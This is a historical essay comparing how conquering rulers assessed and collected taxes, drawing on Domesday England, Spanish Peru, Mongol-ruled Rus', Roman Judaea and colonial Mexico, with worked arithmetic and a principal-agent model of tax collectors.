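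Each account gives the number of hides in a hundred, then the hides that were exempt, those that had paid, and those that had not. "Stane" hundred in Dorset had 63½ hides. The abbots of Winchester and Cerne held just under 18 of them as exempt land. The king had received £13 1s. 8d. from another 43 or so, which is nearly the correct sum. He had received nothing from 2½ hides that a man called Brictuin held from the abbot of Cerne, or from a quarter of a hide that belonged to the abbot of Winchester's villagers. The figures add up to a quarter of a hide too much, a common slip in these accounts. Even so, clerks at Winchester knew that these villagers had not paid on a quarter of a hide.

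Baxter added up the accounts for all five shires. They cover just over 10,000 hides, of which 32% were exempt. The collectors had obtained the tax on 85% of the rest before Easter, and if Wiltshire is typical, an inquiry afterwards raised the share collected or accounted for to 96%. With the total rounded to 10,000:

10,000 hides − 32% exempt = 6,800 liable hides

6,800 × 85% = 5,780 hides paid before Easter

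6,800 × 96% = about 6,530 hides collected or accounted for after the inquiry

At 6 shillings a hide, the 5,780 hides would have brought in £1,734. A collection rate of 85% is far above anything French communities managed for the *taille* six centuries later. The 96% figure calls for caution because it comes from Wiltshire alone, the only shire with accounts from three successive stages of the collection, and because "accounted for" can mean that officials had found out why the money was missing.

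The king's own manors also owed some of the missing money. Cohen found that villagers on royal manors in Wiltshire had paid nothing on almost 240 hides. He suspects that William had told his manors not to pay, since his officials were unlikely to have withheld so much without permission. If Baxter's figure counts this land as unpaid, it makes up nearly a quarter of the 1,020 liable hides still unpaid at Easter in the calculation above, and the collection rate for everybody else was above 85%.

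Teams of four men collected the money in each hundred. Cohen thinks they waited at the hundred court for landholders or their managers to bring it, since four men riding about with several thousand silver pennies would have tempted robbers. The collectors then handed the money to carriers, who took it to Winchester. A receipt for Somerset shows that the carriers delivered £509. They had an allowance of 40 shillings and spent another 9s. 8d. on packhorses, a scribe, wax and leather bags for the coins. They could not account for another 51s. 3d. they had received, which they promised to pay to the king's envoys.

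That loss was about half of one per cent of what they delivered, and the expenses were about the same, so the "share passed on" in the revenue identity was around 99% for this last leg of the journey. Earlier, several teams of Somerset collectors had kept some of the tax, and collectors in Devon had claimed the geld of one hide in each hundred as their customary fee. But the treasury had recorded these sums and who had them.

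It also pursued very small debts. In Wiltshire a certain Walter and his colleagues recovered 5 pence from a man named Gundwin. A Bishop William, probably the bishop of Durham, got back 10s. 9d. that collectors in Chippenham hundred had kept. Bishop Robert of Hereford wrote that collecting the king's money brought much violence to the land, so we should not take a high rate of payment as a sign of consent.

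The accounts are weakest on what was missing from the lists. Cohen knows of only one explicit case of hidden land in them, a "concealed" half-hide. Perhaps little land was hidden, or officials seldom found it. The treasury also did not track individual peasant households. Barons were liable for the tax, their reeves often handled it, and subtenants and peasants provided the coins. William's officials could see which holding had failed to pay, but they mostly could not see how a lord divided the bill among his villagers.

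### What William inherited and what he conceded

Most of this machinery was older than the conquest. English kings had raised large sums from the land since the 990s, first to buy off Viking armies and then to pay a standing fleet. Edward abolished the fleet tax in 1051, but other gelds continued until 1066. William, in Cohen's judgement, acquired a system of direct taxation unique in western Europe, and used it at once. Collecting regular gelds required lists of who owed what, so the lists must have existed before the conquest, along with the hundreds and the courts.

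A high rate of collection in 1086 therefore shows that the Normans had kept a working system going through a change of rulers. This was a smaller achievement than building one, but it was still difficult because they had replaced nearly all the people at the top. Baxter and Lewis, in *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society 1066–1086*, call it the most comprehensive elite takeover in England's recorded history. Each time land passed to a newcomer, somebody had to change a name on a geld list so that the collectors would charge the new holder instead of the previous one.

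The system had also been more productive in the past. The *Chronicle* reports that Cnut, the Danish king who conquered England in 1016, took £82,500 in 1018, although some historians think the country could not have afforded it. England had roughly 69,000 hides and similar units, and if the rest of the country resembled the south-west, William's much-resented geld brought in about £12,000 before Easter. But Cnut's sum was a single tribute payment to a victorious army.

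William had himself given up part of the tax by exempting the home farms of the king and his barons, the land they cultivated directly, which accounted for the 32% of hides that were exempt. This exemption was new under the Normans and moved the burden onto subtenants and peasants. Levi's model would predict such a bargain, since William needed his barons far more than he needed their villagers.

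William needed the barons for the survey as well. No commissioner could have counted the pigs and ploughs on thousands of manors without the landholders' help, and the barons must have realised that the king could use the information to charge them more. Baxter argues that they co-operated because they got something valuable in return. Many had collected their estates piecemeal over twenty years, often with no royal document to prove their right. The survey put their holdings in writing, had them confirmed in open court, and ended with a ceremony in which the barons did homage for their lands. If a baron had refused to take part, his neighbours would have been left to describe his land.

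Domesday is evidence that William could get a powerful class to work for him, which is also how Mann came to see infrastructural power. It does not show that he could have carried out the survey against their will.

The survey stopped at about the River Tees, leaving out Durham and Northumberland, so it is not evidence of Norman control there. Most of the bishop of Durham's land lay north of that limit, which helped make him neutral enough to run the survey.

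We know of no general reassessment of the geld after 1086. Baxter blames William's sudden death and the political trouble that followed, and he distinguishes a record's intended use from its eventual use. That is fair, but the most ambitious use of the survey still remained a plan. No king systematically worked through the disputes either. Lewis calls the survey "immediately effective", by which he means that it transformed the politics of land. There is no comparable sign of change for ordinary taxpayers.

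### Was the land-taking under control?

A king who has lost control of his followers can hardly claim to govern the people they rob. Frank Stenton believed that William and his ministers directed the transfer of English land to Normans and that it never became a scramble. Robin Fleming instead described a land rush in which private seizures made up "well over half the land transference" in some regions, and she saw the survey as an attempt to restore order.

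Baxter thinks her estimate is about ten times too high. The fullest lists of contested land are in Exon, for Devon, Cornwall and Somerset, and the property listed makes up about 7% of the total value of land in those counties. Allowing for unreported seizures, he suggests about 10% for contested land as a whole. He adds that jurors commonly expected a new holder to produce the king's writ or seal, and treated even a marriage or an exchange as suspect if the king had not approved it.

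But the two figures measure slightly different things. Fleming estimated how much of the land that changed hands in particular regions was seized privately. Baxter measured how much of all the land in three shires appeared on a list of complaints. That list gives only a minimum for seizures, because villagers might not have accused a lord who would still be there after the commissioners left, and many of the dispossessed were dead or abroad by 1086. The Exon lists do make a free-for-all in the south-west hard to believe, but they cannot settle what happened in the regions where Fleming's estimates were highest.

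A small case from Hertfordshire partly supports both pictures, because a royal officer used the tax system to steal land and a royal inquiry recorded the theft. Peter de Valognes, the sheriff, confiscated a few acres at Libury from one of the king's free tenants for failing to pay geld, then added them to his own estate. The men of the hundred told the commissioners that the land had never owed any geld.

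### When was the conquest complete?

William demanded a tax in December 1066, around the time of his coronation, and another a year later. According to the *Chronicle*, people paid the first, gave him hostages and afterwards bought back their lands. This resembles tribute more than routine government. We have no figures for either levy. Around the time of the second, Exeter was in revolt and William had to besiege it. On this evidence, William became king in 1066 but had not yet completed the conquest.

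The last great English risings were over by 1071. A tax account for Northamptonshire, written in Old English some time in the following decade, allows a rough comparison with 1086. Cohen quotes the entries for five hundreds, each assessed at 100 hides. Tax had been paid on only about 99 of these 500 hides. Another 150 were waste, land that yielded no tax, and most of the rest was exempt or belonged to the king.

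About 20% of the assessed hides in these hundreds paid, against 58% in the south-west in 1086. The two areas are different, and the five hundreds may not be typical even of Northamptonshire. Still, the account shows that the government knew exactly how much tax it was failing to collect. By 1086 officials had cut the assessments in that part of the shire from 100 hides per hundred to about 40, which probably brought the list closer to what the land could pay.

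The evidence for routine taxation is much clearer by the 1080s. The Domesday entry for the town of Stafford records that the king received geld from its landholders every year, and the south-western accounts show geld being collected. The survey also shows that William could summon the shires, question them and compare their answers.

The early 1070s are the best date for the completion of the conquest if that means the defeated could no longer overturn it, but the evidence supports 1086 if it means the conqueror's government worked routinely across most of the country. The system may have been working for some time before 1086, which is only the first year in which we can see it in detail, and the date applies only south of the Tees. I find the later date more useful because an observer in 1071 could have known that the revolts had failed without knowing whether royal officials at Winchester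 would ever learn of a holding as small as a quarter of a hide in Dorset.

### The geld after Domesday

William's sons went on collecting the geld, usually at 2 shillings a hide. The pipe roll of 1129–30 gives the first figures for most of the kingdom, though several shires are missing. In the totals that Cohen reproduces from the historian Judith Green, Henry I's officials demanded £4,356 for the current year. They received £2,375, pardoned £1,811 and were still owed £170.

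Only 55% of the money demanded had arrived, mostly because Henry had pardoned much of the rest. He had replaced the general exemption for barons' home farms with exemptions that he granted person by person, so he could reward loyal men by letting them off the tax and punish disloyal ones by charging them. Excluding the pardons, his officials had collected 93% of what was due, so they had not lost the ability to collect the tax since 1086. Receipts were low because of the pardons and because the rate was a third of what it had been in 1086.

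Unpaid debts can mislead in the same way. Across all kinds of revenue, including debts from earlier years, the roll records demands of nearly £69,000 and payments of about £23,000. Baxter explains that a baron who owed the king money had a reason to behave, because the king could call in the debt quickly, slowly or not at all.

There are signs, however, that the tax no longer fully followed the Domesday register. The shires that Cohen could compare owed about 15% less than their Domesday assessments implied. Leicestershire, assessed at well over 2,000 taxable units, owed exactly £100, less than half of what its assessment implied. Cohen thinks the shire had made an agreement with the king. Northumberland, which the survey had left out, now owed exactly £100 too. The tax had spread further north, but the round figure looks more like a negotiated sum than one based on a count of land.

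King Stephen, who came to the throne in 1135, promised to abolish the geld but apparently continued to levy it wherever he was in control during the civil war. Henry II collected it only twice, in 1155–6 and 1161–2, and seems to have abandoned another attempt in 1174–5. His son Richard I charged a new land tax to help pay his ransom, and in 1198 tried without success to make every hide equal 100 acres. The government gave up taxing land in this way after 1224. By then it was turning to taxes on movable goods, which brought in much more.

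## Tribute censuses in the Andes, Mongol-ruled Rus' and Roman Judaea

The geld was a tax on land, but many conquerors have taxed people instead. In a tribute census, officials count everyone liable to pay, usually the adult men, and multiply the total by a rate. This takes less work than a land survey, because nobody has to measure fields or settle who owns them, but the results go out of date faster, because land is still there when its holder dies. In Spanish Peru, men were liable only from 18 to 50, and many died or left long before they reached 50. If a counted man leaves, the collector has to find him or make somebody else pay.

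Peru has the fullest record of how a tribute roll becomes outdated. In Rus' (the medieval principalities of what is now Russia, Ukraine and Belarus) and in Judaea, people openly opposed the census itself.

### Counts on knotted cords

The Incas counted their subjects long before the Spanish arrived. They grouped households in tens, hundreds and thousands, recorded the totals on khipus (sets of knotted cords), and demanded labour in proportion. The chronicler Blas Valera wrote that each provincial governor kept a copy of the accounts so that neither the payers nor the collector could falsify them. Some surviving cords are indeed duplicates or near-duplicates.

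In 1566 a Spanish inspector asked the lords of Chucuito, a province on the western shore of Lake Titicaca, how many tributaries they had under the last Incas. One of them, Martín Cari, produced cords recording a count from some forty years earlier, by town and half-town. Noble David Cook's *La catástrofe demográfica andina. Perú 1520-1620* gives the total as 20,280 men, whereas the inspector found 15,404.

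The two numbers measure slightly different things. Cari said the Incas had taxed men from 30 to 60, another witness said 30 to 50, and a third said a tributary was a married man with his own house and fields. Cook suspects that the third answer was closest to the truth and that the others were guesses at a European equivalent. The lords also had a motive to name a late starting age, because the Spaniards were about to set the ages at which men would owe them tribute.

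This uncertainty makes it very hard to estimate the province's population. C. T. Smith estimated about 166,000 people from the cords if tributaries were aged 30 to 60, and 219,000 if they were aged 30 to 50. The research project Dispossessions in the Americas treats the same count as 20,000 households and estimates 100,000 people. The cords recorded only who owed labour, though that record may have been perfectly accurate.

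### Grants without a count

Francisco Pizarro's men captured the Inca ruler in 1532 and took Cusco, the capital, a year later. Pizarro rewarded them with *encomiendas*, rights to take tribute from particular communities, though he had little idea how many people each community contained. As de la Puente Brunke (1991) explains in *Un documento de interés en torno al tributo indígena*, there were almost no official assessments between 1532 and 1548, so a grant-holder could take whatever goods and labour he could extract.

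In 1537 the Crown ordered its officials to find out what communities had paid before the conquest and to set amounts they could bear. Pizarro attempted a general census in about 1538, but the surviving inspection records from 1540 and 1543 list only the names of chiefs and the number of adult men under each, according to Cook's *Avances en el estudio de la población andina colonial*.

The main obstacle was the settlers. In 1542 the Crown issued laws returning every grant to the Crown when its holder died. Francisco's brother Gonzalo, whose own grant brought in 130,000 pesos a year, led a rebellion, and his army killed Peru's first viceroy in January 1546. Salles and Noejovich (2013), in *El repartimiento real de Chucuito en el virreinato del Perú*, point out that the rebels also stood to lose from any official assessment, because until then they had collected tribute without rules. Pedro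 de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer whom the Crown sent to restore order, defeated Gonzalo in 1548 and ordered the first general assessment in 1549. Even then, officials recorded an approximate number of tributaries for only some grants.

So the king of Spain had beaten the Incas by the mid-1530s but did not control the men who had beaten them for him.

### Toledo's inspection

Francisco de Toledo arrived as viceroy in 1569. King Philip II had asked him for a book listing the grants, their holders, the tribute and the number of tributaries, but Toledo decided he needed a much wider inspection. He appointed 63 inspectors, some of them clergy, and in October 1570 set off from Lima to tour the highlands himself.

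The inspectors had to list the married tributaries and their children, the old, the sick and disabled, and the single women. They also had to list absent men, with how long each had been away and where he now lived. They then compared the results with the parish registers of baptisms, marriages and burials, to see whether the *curacas*, the hereditary Andean lords, were hiding people. In Collaguas, a district near Arequipa, they counted 17,548 people:

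4,026 tributaries + 641 older or unfit men + 3,966 boys + 8,915 women = 17,548

Fewer than one person in four was liable, but officials could see from a list of the boys who would become liable in the next few years.

The cross-checking seems to have made the count more complete. In Chucuito, Toledo's inspectors found 17,779 tributaries, 15% more than the count of 1566, even though Toledo had raised the minimum age from 17 to 18. The number of adult men could not have grown that much in a few years, so the earlier inspector had probably missed many.

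Counting people scattered over mountainsides was slow, so Toledo ordered them to move into Spanish-style towns. The programme called for moving at least a million and a half people. His instructions, analysed in *Las lecciones de la historia* (Salles and Noejovich 2008), let people keep their old fields if these lay within a league of the new town. Officials could use land further away to compensate anyone who lost property in the resettlement. In a town, a priest could watch over the whole community and keep the registers that the next inspector would need. Andean nobles tried to buy Toledo off but failed.

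Toledo's instructions called for "certain and fixed" payments, so that each man would know what he owed and nobody would pay for anyone else. In practice, he set a total for each community and divided it into individual shares. The average share was between five and six pesos a year, according to *El corregidor de indios, la corrupción y el Estado virreinal en Perú* (Andrien, 1986), though it varied by region. In the Arequipa district 23,280 men owed 119,264 pesos, or 5.12 each, and in Chucuito 17,779 men owed 80,000 pesos, or 4.50 each.

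The assessments came to 1,384,128 pesos for the whole viceroyalty. Dividing this by the rates for Arequipa and Chucuito suggests between 270,000 and 308,000 tributaries. Smith's figure for the central Andes was 311,257, but he did not name his source. De la Puente Brunke reckoned that 20% of the money went to the priests, 13% to judges and 4% to the curacas. The holders of the grants received most of the rest. The Crown's own communities yielded 236,356 pesos after these costs, or only 17% of the total assessment. Treasury receipts alone therefore badly understate Toledo's reach, since his officials had fixed the payments of hundreds of thousands of people whose money went elsewhere.

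### How the roll decayed

The resettlement was meant to make people easier to count, but it probably also helped to kill them. Cook argues that smallpox, measles and other European diseases spread much faster in the new towns than they had among scattered hamlets. The population around Cusco fell by about 40% between the 1570s and 1600, according to SMU's *440-year-old document sheds new light on native population decline*. The number of tributaries in the Lima treasury district fell from 30,394 in 1580 to 14,690 in 1630.

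Chucuito shows what a fixed demand does to a shrinking community. Smith's figure for the province in about 1628 is 13,364 tributaries. If nobody had reduced the assessment in the meantime, each man's share would have risen by a third:

80,000 pesos ÷ 17,779 men = 4.50 pesos each

80,000 pesos ÷ 13,364 men = 5.99 pesos each

If a tenth of the remaining men had then left to escape the higher charge, the share would have gone up again:

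80,000 pesos ÷ 12,028 men = 6.65 pesos each

Every departure gives those who remain another reason to leave. A recount stops this but reduces the ruler's revenue. Charging 13,364 men the old rate would have raised about 60,100 pesos, so the province would have yielded nearly 20,000 pesos a year less.

Chucuito also had to send 2,200 men at a time to the silver mines of Potosí, under a labour draft called the *mita*. That was one tributary in eight when Toledo set the figure, and would have been one in six by 1628.

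Toledo's own rules made leaving attractive. A man who settled outside his home community lost his right to land there but became a *forastero*, or outsider, who owed neither tribute nor labour at the mines. Cook thinks Toledo allowed the exemption because outsiders were few in the 1570s and he could not imagine many people giving up their land. By the 1680s, 31,348 of the 64,581 adult men in the sixteen provinces subject to the Potosí draft were outsiders. Collaguas, which did not have to send men to Potosí, had 72 outsiders and 2,116 men who were full members of their communities. The contrast suggests that people were escaping the mines more than the tribute.

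Other people had never been on the roll. In 1591, an archbishop visiting the coastal town of Magdalena de Cao found 169 tributaries and another 33 men working on Spanish estates as *yanaconas*, a class of servants whom tribute officials often left out.

By law, the *corregidor*, the Crown's magistrate in each province, had to update his lists of tributaries every three years, and a community could ask for a recount sooner. But contemporaries accused some corregidores of reporting too few tributaries to Lima and keeping the payments of those they left out, and others of making villagers pay for the dead and the absent.

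Andrien tested these accusations by comparing population estimates for the Lima district with the Crown tribute that its treasury received each year. If officials had adjusted payments to the number of taxpayers, the two should have fallen together. The correlation was only 0.27. Receipts ranged from 3,522 pesos in 1590 to a peak of 51,542, and one community sent 37 pesos in 1610 and 1,200 in 1620. He concluded that the system was in ruins by the early seventeenth century, mainly because of corruption and incompetence.

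The test is better evidence of disorder than of theft. The population figures are smooth projections, so late payments would produce a low correlation even if every magistrate was honest. The receipts also come only from the Crown's communities, while the population figures cover the whole district. But Andrien has other evidence that collection was failing. By 1630 the viceroyalty's unpaid tribute stood at 1,654,057 pesos, ten times the treasury's recorded annual collection. One corregidor of Chucuito left office owing the Crown 40,000 pesos, though he may have either stolen the money or been held liable for the tribute of men who no longer existed.

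On paper, Peru's tribute barely changed. Andrien quotes a treasury official who in 1632 put it at 1,384,228 pesos, within 100 pesos of Toledo's total from the 1570s. The amounts for curacas and judges match Toledo's exactly. The official had almost certainly copied an assessment more than fifty years old. The compiler of a surviving 1603 summary of that assessment had already warned that later reductions had changed the value of the grants.

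Outdated entries have also misled historians. A list of 1591 combined new counts with figures left over from Toledo's inspection. The historian George Kubler used it to argue that Toledo's reforms had slowed the population's decline. Cook replied that the decline looked slow only because many of the people on the list had been counted in the 1570s.

### Recounts

Officials did respond to the worst losses. After epidemics in 1589–91, they reassessed most communities, and the viceroy excused the hardest-hit ones from tribute for a year. In some regions, though, corregidores first jailed curacas who had failed to collect the full amount and confiscated their land. Some places were recounted far more often than others. Inspectors visited Jequetepeque on the north coast eight times between 1575 and 1610, but for many other places the compilers of later surveys had no figures newer than Toledo's.

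A general recount took much longer. The Crown pressed for one in the highlands of what is now Bolivia from the 1650s, according to Cole's *Viceregal Persistence versus Indian Mobility*. Successive viceroys put it off because an honest count might have forced them to cut the mine draft, which was supposed to take a seventh of the men with full membership of their communities. A smaller draft would have reduced silver production.

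The Duke of La Palata ordered a census of all 83 Peruvian provinces in 1683. He wanted every province to begin on 1 October, so that nobody could avoid the count by moving, and he asked for eight books that distinguished residents, absentees, outsiders and servants. In the provinces that supplied the mines, people left as soon as they heard about the census, hoping to be in an exempt province when the officials came. Some gave false names. Corregidores risked penalties for omitting anyone and could earn rewards for finding unlisted people, so they wrote down travellers and people known only from a baptismal record. The same man might appear in several places. The highland count should have taken two years at most, but it took five.

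Palata then tried to use the lists to abolish the outsiders' exemption and make tribute and mine labour the duty of each named individual instead of the community. But epidemics had killed many of the listed men, and others fled beyond the Spanish frontier. Curacas had previously met their quotas by renting land to outsiders, running businesses and collecting from women and old men. Now they had to get fixed sums from specific people they had little control over. On at least two occasions, men on their way to the mines attacked their guards and escaped. In 1692 the next viceroy restored the outsiders' exemption from the draft, halved the number of workers and charged outsiders a lower tribute.

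Cole blames Palata for designing his reforms around Toledo's laws and ignoring how people paid in practice. Many of the outsiders who appeared untaxed in the records were already contributing through the curacas. Palata had more detailed lists than any viceroy before him but collected less reliably, because he had tried to do without the intermediaries who made people pay. The next general census did not begin until 1725, after another epidemic, according to *Peruvian Population Census of 1725-1740*.

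### The Mongol count of Rus'

Macmillan's *Russia and the Mongols*, a textbook chapter, dates the Mongol conquest of Rus' to 1237–40. Statmuseum.ru's *Between East and West* cites a chronicle that reports a count at Kyiv in 1245, but the general census came in 1257–59, when the great khan Möngke was having subjects counted across the empire. Officials counted the north-eastern principalities in 1257, leaving out the clergy, and appointed commanders of tens, hundreds, thousands and ten thousands, much as the Incas did. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare reports that they divided the country, apart from Novgorod, into 46 units of nominally 10,000 households. Because 10,000 was a round administrative number, the implied total of 460,000 households is not a usable population figure.

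Novgorod, a rich trading city in the north-west, was a special case because the Mongols had never captured it; their army had turned back in 1238. According to the city's chronicle, envoys arrived in 1257 to demand a tithe and a customs tax. The citizens refused, but gave them presents for the khan and sent them away. Alexander Nevsky, the most powerful of the Rus' princes, who had come with the envoys, removed his own son for siding with the opposition and mutilated his son's advisers.

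The census-takers returned two years later, after a warning that an army was ready to march. The citizens agreed to the count, then rioted when it began, and Alexander had to post guards around the officials at night. The great landowners, the boyars, told the common people to give in, and the Mongols rode through the streets recording the houses. The chronicler complained that the boyars had made things easy for themselves and hard for lesser people, which would make sense if rich and poor households owed the same amount.

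The Mongols controlled the census and tribute collection only briefly. In 1262 people in Rostov, Suzdal and other towns drove out the contractors who collected the tribute. The Mongols held another census in the 1270s, but over the following decades they gradually left collection to the Rus' princes. By the reign of Ivan I of Moscow (1325–1340), the prince collected the tribute and delivered it to the khan.

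At first, having the princes collect tribute mainly made the khans' control cheaper rather than weaker. The khan got silver every year without having to house, pay or protect collectors in hostile towns. He still decided who would be grand prince, and princes competed for his favour with gifts and promises of prompt payment. When the people of Tver killed a Mongol envoy and his men in 1327, Ivan of Moscow joined the army that the khan sent to punish them.

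But the khan held no further general census, so he no longer knew who paid or how much a prince kept. He also had no officials in place to collect the tribute if the princes stopped paying, as they did in the 1370s, when rivals were fighting over the khanate. Khan Tokhtamysh burned Moscow in 1382 and restored the tribute, and two years later the grand prince levied half a rouble from every village. The khan could still send an army, but he relied on Moscow's officials to find the villages and collect from them.

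The 1389 will of the grand prince, Dmitry Donskoy, provides that if the tribute to the khan ever ended, each of his sons would keep what he collected from his own lands. The Mongols had introduced a regular tax, and Moscow inherited the means of collecting it. In Mann's terms, the khans had begun to build infrastructural power in 1257 but by the 1380s relied on the threat of a punitive expedition.

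### The Roman census of Judaea

Rome waited far longer to take a census. Pompey captured Jerusalem in 63 BCE and made Judaea pay tribute, but for most of the next seven decades the Romans ruled through local high priests and kings. The historian Josephus, a Judaean who wrote in Rome in the later first century CE, shows how the Romans could raise money without a register. In 43 BCE Caesar's assassin Cassius demanded 700 talents of silver. Antipater, the leading local politician, divided the collection among several men. His son Herod delivered Galilee's 100 talents first and won Cassius's favour. When four towns failed to pay, Cassius sold their people into slavery.

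Herod later ruled as king with Roman support. In 6 CE the emperor Augustus deposed Herod's son Archelaus and annexed Judaea. Quirinius, the governor of neighbouring Syria, came to register people's property and to dispose of Archelaus's estate. His census was broader than the Andean tribute censuses because it covered property as well as people. Quirinius had the staff for it. One of his officers, according to the officer's tombstone, took a census of the Syrian city of Apamea and counted 117,000 citizens.

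The Gospel of Luke connects this census with the birth of Jesus, but the Gospel of Matthew places the birth under Herod, who died in 4 BCE. Most historians follow Josephus in dating the census to 6 CE.

Josephus writes that Judaeans were at first shocked by the census, but that the high priest Joazar persuaded most of them to declare their property. A man named Judas, whom he calls both a Gaulanite and a Galilean, urged people to revolt. Josephus describes no battle, and the Acts of the Apostles says only that Judas died and his followers scattered, so the rising may have been fairly small. Josephus had a reason to emphasize it, since he blamed the movement Judas founded for the war against Rome that began in 66 CE.

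A remark about the start of that war shows that local notables still collected the tribute after sixty years of Roman administration, even though Rome had held a census. Judaea had fallen behind with its payments, and the magistrates and councillors of Jerusalem went out to the villages and quickly collected the missing 40 talents.

### How long conquerors waited

| | Victory | First count or assessment | Interval |
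|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1532–33 | 1549 (partial); 1570–75 (general) | About 16 years; about 37 years |
| Rus' | 1240 | 1257 (general); 1245 at Kyiv | 17 years; 5 years |
| Judaea | 63 BCE | 6 CE | 68 years |

(There was no year zero, so the last interval is 68 years and not 69.)

William I took about twenty years to survey England, but he had inherited tax lists and used them from the start. The other conquerors' delays had little to do with the difficulty of counting. Each count followed quickly once a ruler wanted direct information and could overrule the people who had been collecting tribute without it. La Gasca ordered an assessment within about a year of defeating the settlers, Möngke's officials reached Rus' six years after he became great khan, and Quirinius began his census in the year Rome annexed Judaea.

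A long interval before a census can therefore have different causes. In Peru it reflected weakness, because the Crown had tried to regulate tribute and failed. Rome could probably have counted Judaea decades earlier, but didn't need to while a loyal king ruled there. Whatever the reason, both the Crown and Rome had limited reach during the interval.

### Did people who resisted the count understand it?

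People who resisted a census may have known what a register would do to them, or they may have been resisting foreign rule, a tax of any kind, or soldiers at the door. To tell these explanations apart, one can ask whether people objected to the count more than to paying, whether those with most to lose objected most, and whether they responded in ways that fitted the rules of the register.

Novgorod is good evidence on the first two points. In 1257 its citizens willingly gave the khan presents but refused regular taxes, so they distinguished a single payment from a yearly one. In 1259 they divided by wealth, and the poor, who expected to bear most of the burden, held out longest. Fear of the Mongols cannot explain that division, since the boyars had as much reason to be afraid.

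The Peruvian evidence from 1683 is even stronger on the third point. People who moved to an exempt province before the count, or gave a false name and birthplace, knew exactly which entries would cost them money. They mostly went where the written rules favoured them, whereas frightened people might have run anywhere.

Judaea is the weakest case. The census arrived together with annexation, so objections to the census can't be separated from objections to Roman rule. Josephus also gives two versions of what Judas said. In his earlier book, Judas calls people cowards for paying tribute to Rome and accepting human masters besides God. In the later one, written almost ninety years after the census, Judas says that the assessment itself amounts to slavery. Only the later version is about registration. There may have been a religious objection too, since in the Bible a plague follows King David's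 census of Israel.

People who understand a register may also want a new one. Andean communities had a legal right to ask for a recount when their numbers fell, and an accurate roll would have lowered their tribute. Martín Cari also tried to use a count to influence what his people would pay when he brought out his cords in 1566. The same villagers might welcome an inspector after an epidemic and hide from the next one, depending on whether they expected him to find fewer or more taxpayers than were on the last list.

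## Collecting through intermediaries or through officials: colonial Mexico

Spanish soldiers and their Indigenous allies took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521. The king of Spain now claimed a large country in which he had almost no officials. He could let the conquerors collect tribute and keep much of it, or he could send officials whom he paid and could dismiss. Over more than a century, the Crown gradually replaced conquerors with officials, within a decade or two in some districts and never in others. The dates of many of these changes survive, so researchers can look for their causes.

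The political scientists Francisco Garfias and Emily Sellars have done this in a series of studies. In *From Conquest to Centralization*, an essay marking 500 years since Tenochtitlan fell, they quote the historian Ross Hassig, who wrote that the real conquest of Mexico "came later, after the battles". They think the conquest was arguably still incomplete when Spanish rule ended three centuries later.

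### Encomenderos and corregidores

As in Peru, an encomienda entitled a settler, the encomendero, to tribute and labour from particular communities. In return he had to defend the district, bear the cost of collecting the tribute and convert the people to Christianity. He collected from local chiefs, whose communities had often paid tribute to the Aztecs, so the Crown added a layer to a working system. He usually held the grant for life, and at first he could leave it to his heirs.

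The Crown got a local defence force without having to pay for one. Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a chronicler of the conquest who held an encomienda, describes fighting in several campaigns against tax revolts in the south-east. But the king received only part of the tribute, and he depended on armed men he could not easily remove. He issued his first decrees against their privileges in 1523, with little effect. The laws of 1542, which set off the settlers' rebellion in Peru, met milder resistance in Mexico, but the king backed down in both places. One encomendero wrote in 1545 that merely announcing limits on the grants had made the Indigenous population more insolent, though he had an interest in saying so.

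A corregimiento was a public office whose holder, the corregidor, collected tribute for the Crown in return for a salary. The authorities in Mexico City typically appointed him for a single year and often then sent him to a different district. He earned much less than an encomendero. The historian Charles Gibson, quoted in a 2021 draft of *Fiscal legibility and state development*, found that even the smallest encomiendas brought in more than the best-paid corregimientos.

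The Crown could keep more of the tribute from the same villages by turning an encomienda into a corregimiento, but it then had to take over the policing and check whether its own official was doing his job.

### When dismissal is worth using

Garfias and Sellars explain the Crown's choice with a model that they adapted from Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017), in *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*. A ruler employs a collector in a distant district, and each year goes as follows:

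1. The collector decides whether to work hard. The ruler cannot see which he chose.
2. The year turns out good or bad by chance. Revenue is high only if the year was good and the collector worked hard.
3. The ruler receives a signal of local conditions, such as a report on the harvest. It is right with probability *q*. At *q* = 0.5 the ruler might as well toss a coin, and at *q* = 1 the signal is never wrong.
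4. The ruler pays the collector and, under one type of contract, may dismiss him.

The ruler's difficulty is that low revenue can mean either a bad year or a lazy collector. In this model, *q* stands for legibility.

Under a bonus contract, the collector receives extra pay when revenue is high and never loses his post. This represents indirect rule, since an encomendero kept a generous share and was very hard to remove. A dismissal contract represents direct rule. The bonus is smaller, and the ruler dismisses the collector if revenue is low when the signal indicated a good year.

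Mayshar and colleagues illustrate their model with numbers for a landlord and a tenant farmer. The example here multiplies those numbers by 100 and applies them to a tax collector. Four years in five are good. The collector would need 10 pesos to make up for the effort of working hard, and his basic wage covers this amount and his living costs whether or not he works hard. Replacing him costs the ruler 200 pesos, including the revenue lost while a new man learns the job. The collector values a peso next year at three-quarters of a peso today.

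With a bonus contract, the calculation is simple. A hard-working collector has an 80% chance of earning the bonus, so it has to be 12.5 pesos to make the effort worthwhile:

0.8 × 12.5 pesos = 10 pesos a year on average

With a dismissal contract, the collector also works to keep his post. Suppose that *q* = 0.9. A collector who shirks always brings in low revenue, so he loses the post whenever the signal reports a good year, which it does 74% of the time. One who works hard loses it only if the year is bad and the signal is wrong, which happens 2% of the time (0.2 × 0.1). Still having the post next year is worth about 9.3 pesos to him today, so the threat of dismissal is worth:

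(0.74 − 0.02) × 9.3 pesos = 6.7 pesos a year

The bonus has to supply only the other 3.3 pesos of the 10, so the ruler saves 6.7 pesos a year. But the ruler dismisses a hard-working collector by mistake in 2% of years. Each mistake costs 200 pesos, which averages 4 pesos a year and leaves the ruler a net gain of 2.7 pesos a year.

If *q* is only 0.6, the threat motivates the collector less, because working hard protects him less. The ruler also makes four times as many mistakes.

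| *q* | Saved on bonuses | Cost of mistaken dismissals | Net gain from using dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 16.0 | −10.6 |
| 0.84 | 6.5 | 6.4 | about 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 4.0 | +2.7 |
| 1.0 | 7.1 | 0 | +7.1 |

All amounts are in pesos a year. Below about 0.84, a ruler does better by promising never to dismiss the collector. That promise is the cheapest way to get the work done with such poor information, though an outsider might take it for weakness or indulgence.

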